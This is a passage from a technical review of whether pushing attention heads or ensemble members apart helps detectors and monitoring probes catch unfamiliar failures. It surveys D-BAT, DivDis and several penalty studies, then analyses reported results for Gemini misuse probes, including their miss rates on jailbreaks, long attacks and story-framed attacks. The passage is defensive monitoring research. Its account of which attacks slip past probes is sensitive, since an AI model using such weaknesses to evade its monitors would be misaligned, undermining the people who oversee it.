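$$\sum_i L_{\text{task}}(f_i)+\lambda_1\sum_{i\neq j} I(f_i,f_j)+\lambda_2\sum_i L_{\text{reg}}(f_i)$$

Each head has an ordinary loss on the labelled data. $I$ is the mutual information between two heads' predictions on the unlabelled data, which is zero when knowing one prediction doesn't help guess the other. The last term keeps each head's mix of predicted labels close to an expected mix, so that a head can't give every unlabelled example the same label.

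Lee and colleagues chose mutual information because two heads can disagree on every text and still rely on the same evidence. Suppose one head flags the first two of four texts. If a second head flags only the other two, the heads disagree on every text, but the second may be using the same cue in reverse, and the mutual information is at its maximum. If the second head instead flags the first and third texts, the mutual information is zero.

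DivDis then chooses a head in a second stage, which ranks the unlabelled examples by how much the heads disagree, obtains labels for the top few (16 by default), and keeps the head that classifies the most correctly. Lee and colleagues tested this on photos of birds. In the training data, every water bird appeared over water and every land bird over land, so background and bird were equally good cues. They measured accuracy on whichever combination of bird and background each method handled worst. A random ensemble scored 34.8 per cent, and DivDis scored 82.4 per cent. Adding the same labelling stage to a random ensemble raised its score only to 36.0 per cent, so most of the gain came from how DivDis trained the heads. An earlier method that makes the heads' gradients perpendicular scored 33.4 per cent.

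DivDis also reached 90.4 per cent on the tumour task, compared with 86.7 per cent for the best of five other methods that use unlabelled data. It did less well at classifying photos of celebrities, where its worst-group accuracy was 55.0 per cent. Another method reached 81.1 per cent on those photos when tuned with labels for the misleading attribute, but only 40.6 per cent without them.

### The unlabelled data have to be right

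In *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification*, Benoit, Jiang and colleagues (2023) found that whether D-BAT and DivDis work depends heavily on the spurious ratio. This is the share of unlabelled examples on which the misleading cue gives the right answer.

D-BAT works best at a ratio of 0, where the misleading cue gives the wrong answer on every unlabelled example. The first model follows that cue, so in a two-class task a second model that always disagrees with it is always right. DivDis works best at 0.5, where the right answer is independent of the misleading cue. Away from these values, accuracy fell by up to 30 percentage points. As the ratio approached 1, both methods fell to chance, because the misleading cue and the right one gave the same answers and disagreement could not separate them.

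This is a serious problem for a detector that uses ordinary traffic as its unlabelled data. Suppose one transcript in 10,000 contains an unseen failure, and the existing detector misses all of these failures and flags 1 per cent of harmless transcripts. The detector is right about 99 per cent of the time, so the spurious ratio is about 0.99. D-BAT would mostly reward the second model for flagging harmless transcripts that the first had passed. To lower the ratio, a developer would have to collect unlabelled data in which failures are far more common, which requires some idea of what the failures look like.

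The choice of network matters too, and using the second-best instead of the best lowered the score by up to 20 points. The best network could also change with the unlabelled data. With one unlabelled set, D-BAT scored 89.2 per cent using a simple network and 56.7 using ResNet-18. With a different set and the same training data, the scores were 55.4 and 77.0. A developer can't easily make this choice for an unseen failure, because finding which combination of network and unlabelled data works requires labelled examples.

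Adding more members did not help. On the bird task, Benoit and colleagues raised the number of D-BAT models from two to five, and accuracy stayed at 57.1 per cent. DivDis's accuracy varied between 48.4 and 51.7 per cent over the same range, and got worse with as many as 64 heads.

They also prove that a diverse set of models need not include an accurate one. For any set of $n$ new examples with two possible labels, there are $2n-1$ models such that any two agree on at most half the examples and none is right on more than half. For instance, given one harmful text and one harmless text, one model could flag both, another neither, and the third only the harmless text. These models meet the definition of diversity, but none labels both texts correctly. Whether diversity helps therefore also depends on the network's tendency to learn sensible features.

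These experiments also assume that someone can pick the best member afterwards. Benoit and colleagues assume a perfect choice, and DivDis uses labels to choose. An attention probe adds its heads' outputs together, so a head that responds to a misleading cue still contributes to every score. If an operator had 16 labelled examples of the new failure, the failure would no longer be unseen, and they could add the examples to the training data.

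D-BAT and DivDis provide the best evidence that disagreement can lead a model to use a new cue. But both need unlabelled samples that resemble the unseen cases, at least in that the relevant cues predict different labels. A diversity penalty on the original training data does not provide such samples.

### Noticing that an input is unfamiliar

Disagreement could still be a useful warning. Pagliardini and colleagues tested this by training ensembles to tell handwritten zeros from ones, then showing them artificial blends of the two digits. Random ensembles were uncertain only near the boundary between the digits, while D-BAT ensembles were also uncertain about strange images far from it.

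In a second test, the ensembles learned five classes of photo from CIFAR-10 and then received photos from CIFAR-100. The random ensembles assigned many of these unfamiliar photos to a known class with a probability above 0.9, while D-BAT gave most of them probabilities below 0.7. D-BAT was slightly less accurate on the familiar classes, at 91.2 per cent against 92 per cent for the random ensembles.

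D-BAT had an advantage, however, because its ensemble members had learned to disagree on the other five classes of CIFAR-10, which are small photos of everyday things, much like those in CIFAR-100. Lower confidence also doesn't necessarily mean catching more unfamiliar inputs at a fixed false positive rate.

When an attention probe's heads disagree, their opposed outputs cancel, so the probe's score doesn't show this warning. The operator would have to record the disagreement separately, and could then send disputed texts to a language model for a second check even when the score is low.

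Most unfamiliar transcripts will be harmless, though. Suppose that out of a million transcripts, 100 contain an unseen failure and 20,000 are unfamiliar for innocent reasons, such as a new programming language. If the heads disagreed on all of these and on nothing else, only about one flag in 200 would be correct. Checking for disagreement would also miss any failure that every head scores as harmless.

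Forcing heads apart on the training data might even make their disagreement less useful as a warning. In experiments by Abe and colleagues, the images on which disagreement rose most were mostly ones that an ordinary ensemble would have classified correctly. If the same happens in a probe, the heads will disagree more on familiar, harmless texts, and unfamiliar ones will stand out less. The constant offsets that Jeffares and colleagues found would raise disagreement equally on every input.

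A warning also doesn't show which member to trust. Yunis tried weighting the language models in an ensemble separately for each token, by either their uncertainty or their distance from the ensemble's prediction. On Wikipedia, weighting by uncertainty gave a cross-entropy of 7.69 and weighting by distance gave 7.67, compared with 7.68 for a plain average. Yunis suspects that neither measure can tell a member that is different and right from one that is different and wrong.

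## Does pushing attention heads apart help on unfamiliar data?

Attention heads belong to one model and share most of it, so results for ensembles of separate models may not apply to them. Researchers have penalised similarity between parts of a single model in image classifiers, translation systems, language models and medical detectors. The penalties often raised accuracy on ordinary test data and sometimes lowered it. Two of the studies compared models with and without the penalty on shifted data. Adding the penalty alone raised accuracy by half a percentage point on bird photos and by at least five percentage points on an artificial task, and it raised AUROC by 0.01 on forged faces.

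### Birds on the wrong background

Unlike D-BAT and DivDis, the input-gradient penalty of Nicolicioiu and colleagues needs no unlabelled data from outside the training set. They tested it on Waterbirds, where the background is a misleading cue, as in the DivDis bird test. The bird appears against its usual background in 4,555 training photos and against the wrong one in 240.

| Training | Accuracy on familiar photos | Accuracy on shifted photos |
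|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 96.55 | 83.37 ± 0.44 |
| With penalty | 96.99 | 83.87 ± 0.79 |
| Ordinary, best head only | 96.50 | 85.70 ± 1.64 |
| With penalty, best head only | 96.99 | 87.96 ± 0.14 |

The penalty alone added 0.5 points on the shifted photos, which is within the spread of the results. For the last two rows, Nicolicioiu and colleagues set the output of every head but one to zero and scaled up the remaining head. They kept whichever head was most accurate on labelled photos from the shifted distribution. Selecting this head added 2.3 points after ordinary training and 4.1 after training with the penalty. So the penalty produced a head that relied less on the background, but the full model, which combines all the heads, hardly benefited.

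The other task, MNIST-CIFAR, pairs digits with vehicles as Yunis did, and the model has to name the vehicle. The digit matches the vehicle in 90 per cent of the training images but is uninformative at test time, so a model that used only the digit would score 50 per cent. Ordinary training reached 56.87 per cent. Adding the penalty and choosing a head each raised this to between 62 and 65 per cent, and doing both raised it to 70.08 per cent. The penalty alone therefore added at least five points, the best result for this kind of penalty on shifted data.

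Nicolicioiu and colleagues also checked what each head had learned, using images in which the digit and the vehicle were unrelated. After ordinary training, many heads' predictions depended partly on both. With the penalty, most heads' predictions depended on either the digit or the vehicle. The heads had specialised, as a developer would want them to in a detector.

However, the misleading cue is wrong in 10% of MNIST-CIFAR training images and 5% of Waterbirds training images. On those images the ordinary loss stays high until the model uses the right cue, so the penalty only has to strengthen an existing pressure. A failure family held out of training provides no such examples. The penalty's strength also gave the penalised model one more setting to tune on the labelled shifted images.

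As with DivDis, selecting a head requires labelled examples, which don't exist for an unseen failure. Familiar data can't be used instead. After training with the penalty, the best single head and the full model both scored 96.99 per cent on familiar photos but differed by four points on the shifted ones. Nicolicioiu and colleagues therefore call their results for the selected head an upper bound.

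Keeping one head also suits a bird classifier better than a detector. The background never determines what kind of bird is in the picture, so the classifier loses nothing by dropping the heads that use it. A detector has to catch both destruction and secrecy. If an operator kept only the secrecy head because it caught the latest failure, the detector would miss destructive actions it had caught before.

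### More distinct heads, fewer right answers

In 2018, Li and colleagues tested three penalties that push heads apart on Chinese–English translation. Each raised the BLEU score, which measures the overlap between a translation and a human reference. The score was 24.13 without a penalty, 24.42 with the penalty on attended positions, 24.64 with the one on value vectors, 24.78 with the one on outputs and 24.60 with all three. All the tests used standard test sets. The penalty on attended positions helped least, and it is the closest of the three to the usual proposal for detectors, which penalizes attention weights.

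Li and colleagues suggest this is because attending to different positions may not be what makes multiple heads useful for translation. They conclude from the low position score of 0.007 that almost all the heads already attended to the same positions. But the score adds up the overlap over every token in a sentence, and the formula also compares each head with itself. Even eight sharply focused heads that never overlapped would therefore score only about 0.04 on a 25-token sentence, so the low score is weak evidence that the heads attended to the same positions.

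More recent results are less favourable. *Efficient Neural Controlled Differential Equations via Attentive Kernel Smoothing* describes a time-series classifier with several heads, each of which weights the measurements differently. The researchers trained a five-head version to recognise hand gestures from motion data, with a penalty on the cosine similarity between the heads' attention weights.

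| Classifier | Highest similarity between heads | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | 0.383 | 86.36 ± 1.45 |
| Basic, with penalty | 0.120 | 80.68 ± 1.82 |
| With convolutional layers | 0.222 | 92.05 ± 1.12 |
| With convolutional layers and penalty | 0.069 | 87.50 ± 1.55 |

The penalty pushed the heads apart as intended, but accuracy fell by about five points in both versions. According to the paper, some heads attended to noise because this kept them distinct from the others. This is the risk described earlier for probes.

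Diversity can still look beneficial if we compare only the two versions without a penalty. Adding convolutional layers, which let each head use neighbouring measurements when setting its weights, made the heads both more distinct and more accurate. Better features probably caused both changes, and forcing the heads further apart reduced accuracy. The experiment used only one penalty strength, 0.1, and an ordinary test set, so a weaker penalty might have done less damage, and the effect on shifted data is unknown.

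Wen and colleagues found a smaller drop in accuracy in their bird species classifier, from 74.1 per cent without their diversity and concentration terms to 73.4 per cent with them. When they added the same terms to a model that was also learning from a stronger teacher network, accuracy rose from 78.3 to 78.5 per cent. They did not test the two terms separately, and none of these tests used shifted data.

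They also measured how well the attention maps identified the parts of a photo that mattered to the model. One test reveals the most attended pixels first and tracks how quickly the model's confidence in the right species rises. The version that used only the two attention terms did better than the original on this test but was less accurate. Cleaner attention maps help people inspect a decision, but they aren't evidence that the detector catches more failures.

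### Decorrelated adapters and hallucination

A language model hallucinates when it makes false or unsupported statements. Chakrabarti and Balachundhar (2025), in *Neural Diversity Regularizes Hallucinations in Language Models*, tried to reduce hallucination by running each input through several parallel streams of one small, frozen model, Qwen2.5-0.5B. Each stream had its own adapters, which are small trainable matrices added to the model's layers, and a learned weighting combined the streams' final hidden states.

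Their penalty, known as Barlow Twins, compares the hidden states of two streams across a batch of text. It computes the correlation between every coordinate in one stream and every coordinate in the other, and pushes this table of correlations towards the identity matrix. This discourages correlation between different coordinates, but encourages each coordinate to match its counterpart in the other stream. Two identical streams would satisfy the penalty perfectly if the coordinates within each stream were uncorrelated with one another. The penalty is therefore an odd choice for making streams differ, although in practice the streams did become less alike.

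Chakrabarti and Balachundhar measured similarity with an index that is 1 when streams are identical and 0 when they are perpendicular. The table lists versions with four streams and their average improvement over a one-stream model on six hallucination benchmarks.

| Version | Similarity of streams | Improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Shared adapters | 0.999 | 0.5% |
| Shared adapters, penalty | 0.999 | 1.4% |
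| Separate adapters | 0.354 | 2.9% |
| Separate adapters, penalty | 0.153 | 4.9% |
| Separate adapters in attention layers only, penalty | 0.411 | 12.8% |

With separate adapters, adding the penalty raised the improvement from 2.9 to 4.9 per cent. The largest gain came from restricting the adapters and the penalty to the attention layers, which raised the improvement to 12.8 per cent but made the streams more alike, so the most diverse version was not the best. The table has no version with adapters in the attention layers and no penalty, so we can't tell how much of the 12.8 per cent came from the penalty.

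The paper's main figure plots reliability against the number of streams, not their diversity, so the rise and fall it shows does not quite establish that too much diversity hurts. On HaluEval's question-answering test, for example, the score was 0.406 with two streams, 0.451 with four and 0.370 with eight. Chakrabarti and Balachundhar explain the decline with a theorem that assumes streams become more correlated as their number grows, so on their own account the problem with eight streams is too little diversity.

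Varying the strength of the penalty is a better test of whether diversity can go too far. With two streams, moving from the weakest range of strengths to the strongest raised the same question-answering score from 0.320 to 0.398. Scores on summaries peaked at a middle strength and then fell. Strengthening the penalty also made the model worse at predicting ordinary text, from 0.786 to 0.814 bits per byte (lower is better).

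The paper's headline improvement of 14.6 per cent uses the best number of streams for each benchmark, chosen from the benchmark results. About 70 per cent of the improvement comes from three HaluEval tests, in which the model judges whether a text contains a hallucination. Random answers would score about 0.5 on these tests, and the best scores were 0.516, 0.451 and 0.502. The original model scored below chance, so the diverse version mostly rose to about chance, which would not be a useful gain for a detector.

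Chakrabarti and Balachundhar also tested Li and colleagues' head-disagreement penalty on the same language model. They report an average improvement of 1.7 per cent on the hallucination benchmarks and a loss of 1.1 per cent on tests of knowledge and general ability. The individual scores they list give an improvement of about 4 per cent on hallucination, mostly from the summary test, while scores on both versions of TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, got slightly worse. The gain is small by either figure. The benchmarks did differ from the general text used for training, but the study did not hold out a kind of error or control how much the test data differed from the training data.

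### Many patches, one diagnosis

Pathologists' digital slides pose nearly the same problem as long transcripts. A slide can be 50,000 pixels wide, so software cuts it into thousands of small patches, and often only a few contain a tumour. The label marks the whole slide as cancerous or not, without identifying the cancerous patches. A common solution is to run each patch through a pretrained network and average the results with learned attention weights, much as an attention probe averages over tokens.

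Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Attention-Challenging Multiple Instance Learning for Whole Slide Image Classification*, found that a single attention head tends to concentrate on a few patches. In all three datasets, the ten most attended patches received more than 85 per cent of the attention. Their method, ACMIL, uses several heads and penalises the average cosine similarity between the heads' attention weights. It also randomly hides some of the most attended patches during training. The table shows AUROC with features from a network pretrained on everyday photos.

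| Slides | One head | ACMIL without penalty | ACMIL with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAMELYON16 (cancer in lymph nodes) | 0.790 | 0.796 | 0.841 |
| BRACS (breast tumours) | 0.723 | 0.760 | 0.754 |
| LBC (cell samples) | 0.798 | 0.809 | 0.821 |

The penalty clearly helped on CAMELYON16, but on the other two datasets the differences were about the size of the variation between runs. The gains were larger with features from a network pretrained on pathology slides, with AUROC rising from 0.859 to 0.888 on BRACS and from 0.837 to 0.901 on LBC. These are the strongest results for a penalty on attention weights, and the comparison is good because only the penalty changed.

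ACMIL differs from an ordinary attention probe in ways that may explain why the penalty worked. The pretrained network processes each patch separately, so a tumour in one patch does not affect the features of another. Moving a head to a new patch therefore gives it new evidence, whereas moving a head to a new token in a language model may only give it a copy of the same cue.

ACMIL also makes it hard for a head to satisfy the penalty without affecting the prediction. A probe's head can do this by shrinking its value vector to zero, but ACMIL's heads have no separate value vectors. The final prediction uses the plain average of all the heads' attention weights, so every head has an equal share in deciding which patches count. During training, each head also has its own classifier with its own loss for wrong diagnoses, so moving to an uninformative patch directly increases that head's loss.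 Adding this loss resembles setting $\lambda$ slightly below 1 in negative correlation learning, and a developer could add the same kind of loss to a probe.

Zhang and colleagues also plotted the tumour patches of one slide, which formed two visually distinct clusters. A single head attended mainly to one cluster. Of five heads trained with ACMIL, four divided up that cluster and only one covered the other. One slide is weak evidence, but the networks that Yunis trained on digits and photos were similarly slow to stop relying on the old cue. If this is typical, a detector might need many heads before one of them attends to a neglected cue.

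None of these experiments tested the penalty on unfamiliar data. Zhang and colleagues trained and tested on slides from the same collections, and they present the penalty as a remedy for overfitting with only a few hundred slides. They mention that differences in staining and scanning can mislead such models, but did not test on slides from an outside hospital. The neglected tumour patterns also differ from unseen failures because they appeared in correctly labelled training slides.

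### Forged faces from a new source

Deepfake detection is closer to the question because it is a detection task and researchers routinely test detectors on forgeries from a different source than the training data. Zhao, Zhou and colleagues (*Multi-attentional Deepfake Detection*, 2021) trained a network with several attention heads on FaceForensics++, which has 1,000 real videos and four forged versions of each. They then tested it on Celeb-DF, a separate collection of forgeries.

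Without extra measures, the heads collapsed onto the same region of the face, so Zhao and colleagues added a penalty based on the features each head picks out. Each head has a centre, a running average of its features, and the loss rises when two heads' centres are too close or when a head's features stray from its own centre. The heads then moved to separate regions, but attention maps showed that they all still responded most strongly to facial landmarks. Direct observations like this, of heads that attend to different places but use much the same evidence, are rare.

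To correct this, Zhao and colleagues also changed the training images. For each image, they picked one head at random and blurred the regions it attended to, so the network had to find signs of forgery elsewhere. They also tried erasing those regions.

| Training | Accuracy, FaceForensics++ | AUROC, Celeb-DF |
|---|---|---|
| One head, no penalty or blurring | 97.26 | 0.673 |
| Four heads, no penalty or blurring | 96.74 | 0.649 |
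| Four heads, penalty | 97.38 | 0.659 |
| Four heads, penalty and erasing | 97.24 | 0.644 |
| Four heads, penalty and blurring | 97.60 | 0.674 |

In the four-head networks, the penalty raised AUROC on the new forgeries by 0.010, and blurring raised it by another 0.016. Blurring also helped when Zhao and colleagues replaced their penalty with a different auxiliary loss, raising AUROC from 0.642 to 0.664. So blurring, which removes evidence that one head already used, seems to have helped more on the new forgeries than pushing the heads apart.

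In the first row of the table, a network with one head and none of these measures reached 0.673 on the new forgeries, practically the same as the full method with four heads. Adding heads had made the detector worse, and the penalty and the blurring together only made up for that loss. A comparison limited to networks with four heads would not have shown this, so a test of a diversity penalty on a probe should include a well-tuned probe with one head.

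The differences may also be partly noise. Zhao and colleagues don't report how much scores vary between training runs. With the full method, the AUROC on Celeb-DF was 0.657 for two heads, 0.669 for three and 0.668 for five, which is a larger variation than the effect of the penalty. An AUROC of 0.67 is too low for most practical uses.

Both collections consist of forged faces, so Celeb-DF is a new source of a familiar failure. That corresponds to a new format rather than a new failure family. Even on this easier test, the heads matched a single head only when training included altered images.

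### The results side by side

The table compares training with and without each penalty. It leaves out gains that depended on choosing a head with labelled data. Accuracy is in per cent.

| Study | What the penalty compared | Test | Shifted data? | Without → with penalty | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nicolicioiu and colleagues | Input gradients | Waterbirds | Yes | Accuracy 83.4 → 83.9 | Same model; settings tuned on shifted data |
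| Nicolicioiu and colleagues | Input gradients | MNIST-CIFAR | Yes | Accuracy 56.9 → 62 or more | Same model; settings tuned on shifted data |
| Zhao and colleagues | Features picked out by each head | Celeb-DF | Yes, new source | AUROC 0.649 → 0.659 | Four heads in both; one head scored 0.673 |
| Chakrabarti and Balachundhar | Hidden states of parallel streams | Six hallucination benchmarks | Not controlled | Improvement 2.9% → 4.9% | Separate adapters in both |
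| Zhang and colleagues | Attention weights | Three sets of pathology slides | No | Change in AUROC from −0.006 to +0.064 | ACMIL in both |
| *Efficient Neural Controlled Differential Equations via Attentive Kernel Smoothing* | Attention weights | Hand gestures | No | Accuracy 92.1 → 87.5 | Same model; one penalty strength |
| Wen and colleagues | Attention weights, plus a concentration term | Bird species | No | Accuracy 74.1 → 73.4 | Same model; the two terms not separated |
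| Li and colleagues | Head outputs | Chinese–English translation | No | BLEU 24.13 → 24.78 | Same model |

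## What do tests on language-model monitors show?

Nobody seems to have trained the same language-model monitor with and without a head-diversity penalty and compared the two on shifted data. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* incidentally provides the nearest evidence. It tested a probe designed by AlphaEvolve, which has an orthogonality penalty in its loss, and probes without one on several kinds of shifted data.

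### Training and test data for the Gemini probes

The training set was small and consisted mostly of short prompts: 1,928 requests for help with cyberattacks, 1,206 harmless prompts and 41 multi-turn attacks. Its ordinary user traffic came from one Google product, while the test traffic came from another and was all about coding. The test data also included long prompts, 17,108 jailbreaks and 431 attacks rewritten as stories, none of which the probes had trained on.

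Kramár and colleagues started with 2,147 long attacks but removed 1,711 because the underlying request also appeared in the training data, leaving 436 for validation and testing. The published miss rates are all consistent with a final test set of 231 prompts. At that size, each missed prompt would add 0.43 percentage points to the miss rate, so small differences on long attacks mean little.

They trained each design from 100 random starting points, kept the copy with the lowest error on validation data, and used the same data to set the threshold. The test error averages the error rates on all the test sets, using the error weights described earlier. For comparison, Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted to classify the same requests, had a test error of 2.04 per cent.

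### What the search found

AlphaEvolve started from an ordinary attention probe and generated about 2,500 designs. It scored them on short and long prompts but not on jailbreaks, so the jailbreaks are the cleaner test of how well these designs generalise.

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* reports test results for two of the designs. The early design takes the highest contribution any token makes to each head, an approach called MultiMax, and combines the heads using learned weights. The final design adds learned gates, each head's lowest contribution, an L1 penalty and the orthogonality penalty.

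The most useful comparison without a penalty is an attention probe that looks at ten tokens at a time. If $\alpha_j$ is a head's attention weight for token $j$ and $v_j$ is the token's contribution, the average for the window ending at token $t$ is

$$\bar v_t=\frac{\sum_{j=t-9}^{t}\alpha_j v_j}{\sum_{j=t-9}^{t}\alpha_j}$$

The probe uses the highest of these averages, so a short harmful request can still affect the score when it is surrounded by a million tokens of code. The table compares this windowed probe with an ordinary attention probe and the two searched designs. All figures are percentages.

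| Probe | Test error | Long harmless prompts flagged | Long attacks missed | Jailbreaks missed | Story attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary attention | 3.53 | 0.0 | 87.88 | 2.40 | 43.39 |
| Windowed attention | 2.64 | 1.23 | 3.03 | 2.41 | 42.46 |
| Searched, early, no penalty | 2.87 | 1.11 | 7.79 | 42.28 | 28.07 |
| Searched, final, with penalty | 2.53 | 1.72 | 4.76 | 11.28 | 27.61 |

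The final design missed 31 percentage points fewer jailbreaks than the early one, but this is not strong support for the penalty, because the two attention probes have no penalty and missed only 2.4 per cent. The search started from an attention probe, so it seems to have lost most of that probe's ability to catch jailbreaks and then recovered much of it.

The searched designs caught more story attacks than either attention probe. But the early design did so without the penalty, and the final design caught about two more of the 431 attacks than the early one, a gain of less than half a percentage point.

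The final design has a lower test error than the early one only because it does better on the jailbreaks. If we apply the stated weights to the published error rates, the early design does slightly better on everything else combined. (This calculation gives the final design a test error of 4.2 per cent instead of the reported 2.53, so the paper must compute its average somewhat differently.) The jailbreaks apply the same list of tricks to every attack, so a probe that fails on a few of the tricks can have a much higher error rate.

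The advantage also nearly disappears when missed attacks have a weight of 1 instead of 5, as they did in an earlier version of the study. The lower weight favours a stricter threshold. With it, the early design missed 51.51 per cent of jailbreaks and the final design missed 47.28 per cent, and both had a test error of 0.96 per cent. The windowed attention probe missed 7.67 per cent and had a test error of 0.88 per cent. If the final design's heads had learned to recognise jailbreaks in new ways, we would expect more of the advantage to remain at a stricter threshold.

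### Why the penalty can't take the credit

The final design differs from the early one in at least four ways, and the study contains no ablation, a test that removes one component and leaves the rest unchanged. The improvement might come from the gates alone or from using the lowest contributions. The published pseudocode also doesn't specify the strength of the orthogonality penalty, so we can't tell whether it was strong enough to affect the heads.

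The penalty survived the search, but this is weak evidence that it helped. An evolutionary search keeps whole programs, so a useless component can survive if the rest of the program scores well. The instructions to AlphaEvolve's language model also included a request for "a crazy idea", and the best late programs contained comments about ideas such as "Holographic Attention". Kramár and colleagues believe a large early improvement in the search came from lucky random starts.

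Chance could also explain the 0.34-percentage-point difference in test error between the two designs. Keeping the best of 100 trained copies instead of a middling one typically lowered test error by about 0.3 points, and the average reduction across architectures was 0.8 points.

To compare designs more carefully, Kramár and colleagues repeatedly resampled the trained copies, picked the best on validation data each time, and counted how often one design beat another on the test data. The final searched design beat the ordinary attention probe more than 96 per cent of the time, but was about even with the windowed attention probe, which won 51 per cent of the time. They do not report this comparison between the early and final searched designs.

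They also tested the designs on public datasets about truthfulness, ethics and news, using hidden states from another model, Gemma 2 9B. The median AUROC was 0.9834 for ordinary attention, 0.9833 for the final searched design and 0.9830 for the early one. The training and test data came from the same distributions, so a diversity penalty had little room to help, but the results also show no sign of a general benefit.

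Even a clean ablation of this probe would not show whether diversity penalties on attention heads help catch unseen failures, because the probe has no attention weights and its penalty acts on projection weights.

The study's windowed attention probe handled one shift well, missing only 3 per cent of long attacks while the ordinary attention probe missed 88 per cent. A better pooling rule produced this gain, and training the ordinary probe on long prompts had a similar effect, but neither change involved making the heads differ.

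### Ten heads or twenty

If a detector misses failures because it has too few distinct cues, adding heads might help even without a diversity penalty. Kramár and colleagues tested three kinds of probe with 10 and 20 heads. The table gives the probes' test errors, in per cent, under both weightings of missed attacks.

| Probe | 10 heads, weight 5 | 20 heads, weight 5 | 10 heads, weight 1 | 20 heads, weight 1 |
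|---|---|---|---|---|
| Windowed attention | 2.64 | 2.74 | 0.88 | 0.87 |
| Windowed in training, MultiMax in use | 2.50 | 4.50 | 0.95 | 10.07 |
| MultiMax in training and use | 5.35 | 38.14 | 2.34 | 11.96 |

Under the main weighting, doubling the number of heads raised the error in all three pairs. The increase was negligible for windowed attention, where the error fell under the other weighting. The two MultiMax probes got much worse under both weightings.

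The worst result was a rise in false alarms. The probe that used MultiMax throughout flagged 7.76 per cent of long harmless prompts with 10 heads and 82.14 per cent with 20. A likely reason is that a maximum grows with the number of tokens, and the probe adds up the outputs of its heads. If harmless tokens made random contributions to a head that followed a bell curve, the highest of 1,000 contributions would average about 3.2 standard deviations above the mean, and the highest of 900,000 about 4.8. Moving from short prompts to very long ones would then raise each head's output by 1.6 standard deviations, and the total by 16 with 10 heads and 32 with 20, while the threshold would stay at the level set on short validation prompts. Real tokens are not independent, and training might make each of 20 heads contribute less, but the example shows how extra heads can multiply an error they share.

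In the second row of the table, the probe with 20 heads caught more attacks but also raised more false alarms, so counting only the attacks caught would overstate the benefit of the extra heads. At the main weighting, the share of multi-turn attacks that the probe missed fell from 22.01 to 15.44 per cent. False alarms rose from 11.48 to 24.59 per cent on harmless multi-turn conversations about security, and from 1.85 to 6.53 per cent on long harmless prompts.

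Kramár and colleagues did not measure how similar the heads were. The additional heads may have duplicated the first ten, in which case a diversity penalty could have reduced the duplication. Alternatively, they may have responded to new cues that also occur in harmless prompts.

In *attention probes*, the research group EleutherAI tested such probes on two small Gemma models, using dozens of text classification tasks. Probes with two heads were usually more accurate than those with one, and probes with eight were usually more accurate than those with two. However, the test examples were a random fifth of each dataset, so they resembled the training examples. EleutherAI also used no diversity penalty, so the report doesn't supply the missing ablation.

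The paper measured how evenly each head spread its attention. The spread generally increased with the number of heads, so individual heads became less selective even as accuracy improved. A penalty that encourages concentrated attention, like the one from Lin and colleagues, would counter this tendency, but it is unknown whether that would help or hurt on unfamiliar data.

### Heads that train separately

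In *AP-OOD*, Hofmann, Huber and colleagues (2026) built a detector of unfamiliar text whose heads barely affect one another during training. It needs no examples of unfamiliar text to train on, although they used some to choose its settings. In the main experiment, the detector read the hidden states of a model trained to summarise BBC news articles and had to detect inputs from other sources, such as CNN articles, Reddit posts and casual dialogues.

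Each head $j$ has a vector $w_j$, which it uses to compute attention weights and also to turn the result into a number. The head takes an attention-weighted average of a text's hidden states, $\bar z_j$, and compares it with a similar average over the whole training collection, $\mu_j$. The detector adds up the squared differences:

$$d^2=\sum_{j=1}^{M}\left(w_j^\top\bar z_j-w_j^\top\mu_j\right)^2$$

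where $M$ is the number of heads. Training minimises the average of $d^2$ over familiar texts, minus $\sum_j\log\|w_j\|^2$. The second term rules out silent heads, because the loss would become infinite if any $w_j$ shrank to zero.

This loss is a sum of separate terms, one for each head, so under plain gradient descent each head trains independently of the others. Hofmann and colleagues confirmed this by training a one-head detector and a two-head detector, with one head in each starting from the same vector. After 500 steps, those two heads were still identical. In a misuse probe, by contrast, all the heads are trained on the error of their combined score.

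Two heads with the same starting vector would stay identical throughout training, so training heads separately doesn't guarantee that they will differ. In practice, random starting vectors seem to have been enough to make them differ. Hofmann and colleagues trained heads without a diversity penalty, plotted the attention of selected heads on four unfamiliar texts, and saw distinct patterns. They found the patterns hard to interpret, so we don't know whether those heads used different evidence.

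The researchers compared adding heads with adding queries inside a head. The queries in one head share a single softmax, so giving more attention to one leaves less for the others. When the researchers repeated training with different numbers of queries, the matching queries did not stay the same. A detector with many queries and few heads also overfitted when trained on only 10,000 texts.

The next table compares detectors with different numbers of heads but the same total number of parameters. The last column gives the share of unfamiliar texts that each detector missed when its threshold was set to flag 5 per cent of familiar texts.

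| Heads | Queries per head | AUROC | Unfamiliar texts missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,024 | 0.893 | 30.4% |
| 8 | 128 | 0.973 | 11.6% |
| 64 | 16 | 0.985 | 5.8% |
| 512 | 2 | 0.991 | 3.6% |
| 1,024 | 1 | 0.986 | 5.7% |

Many heads clearly beat one head with the same number of parameters, unlike in the Gemini tests. Separate training is a plausible reason, though the two studies differ too much to isolate the cause. Training heads separately makes them more like a random ensemble, which was hard to improve in earlier experiments by forcing its members to differ. This is another reason to give each head its own loss.

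Hofmann and colleagues also tested a score that uses only the head with the strongest signal. It missed 10.5 per cent of unfamiliar texts, against 5.9 per cent for the sum over all heads. A single-head score might suit cases where one head detects what all the others overlook, but in this comparison weak evidence from many heads was more useful.

These tests measured whether the detector notices unfamiliar text, which is not the same as detecting misbehaviour. The scores were also much lower on Pythia-160M, a small language model of the type that chatbots use. There, the detector's average AUROC was 0.867, and it missed 56 per cent of unfamiliar texts at the same threshold.

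### Attention or a plain average

A penalty on attention weights can affect detection only if detection depends on where the heads attend. Mean pooling, the alternative, gives every token the same weight. Hofmann and colleagues illustrate its weakness with two-token texts. Suppose the tokens of a familiar text lie near (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and those of an unfamiliar text near (−1, 1) and (1, −1). Both texts average to about (0, 0), so a detector that uses only the average can't tell them apart, but one with a head that attends to tokens near (1, 1) can.

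They tested this on the news summariser by multiplying the relevance scores by a constant $\beta$ before the softmax. At $\beta=0$ the weights are equal, which makes the method a form of mean pooling. The detector missed 58.6 per cent of unfamiliar texts at $\beta=0$ and 4.0 per cent at $\beta=0.25$. The two versions had the same settings apart from $\beta$, so this is good evidence that attention helped on that task, but it doesn't show that the heads needed to attend to different tokens.

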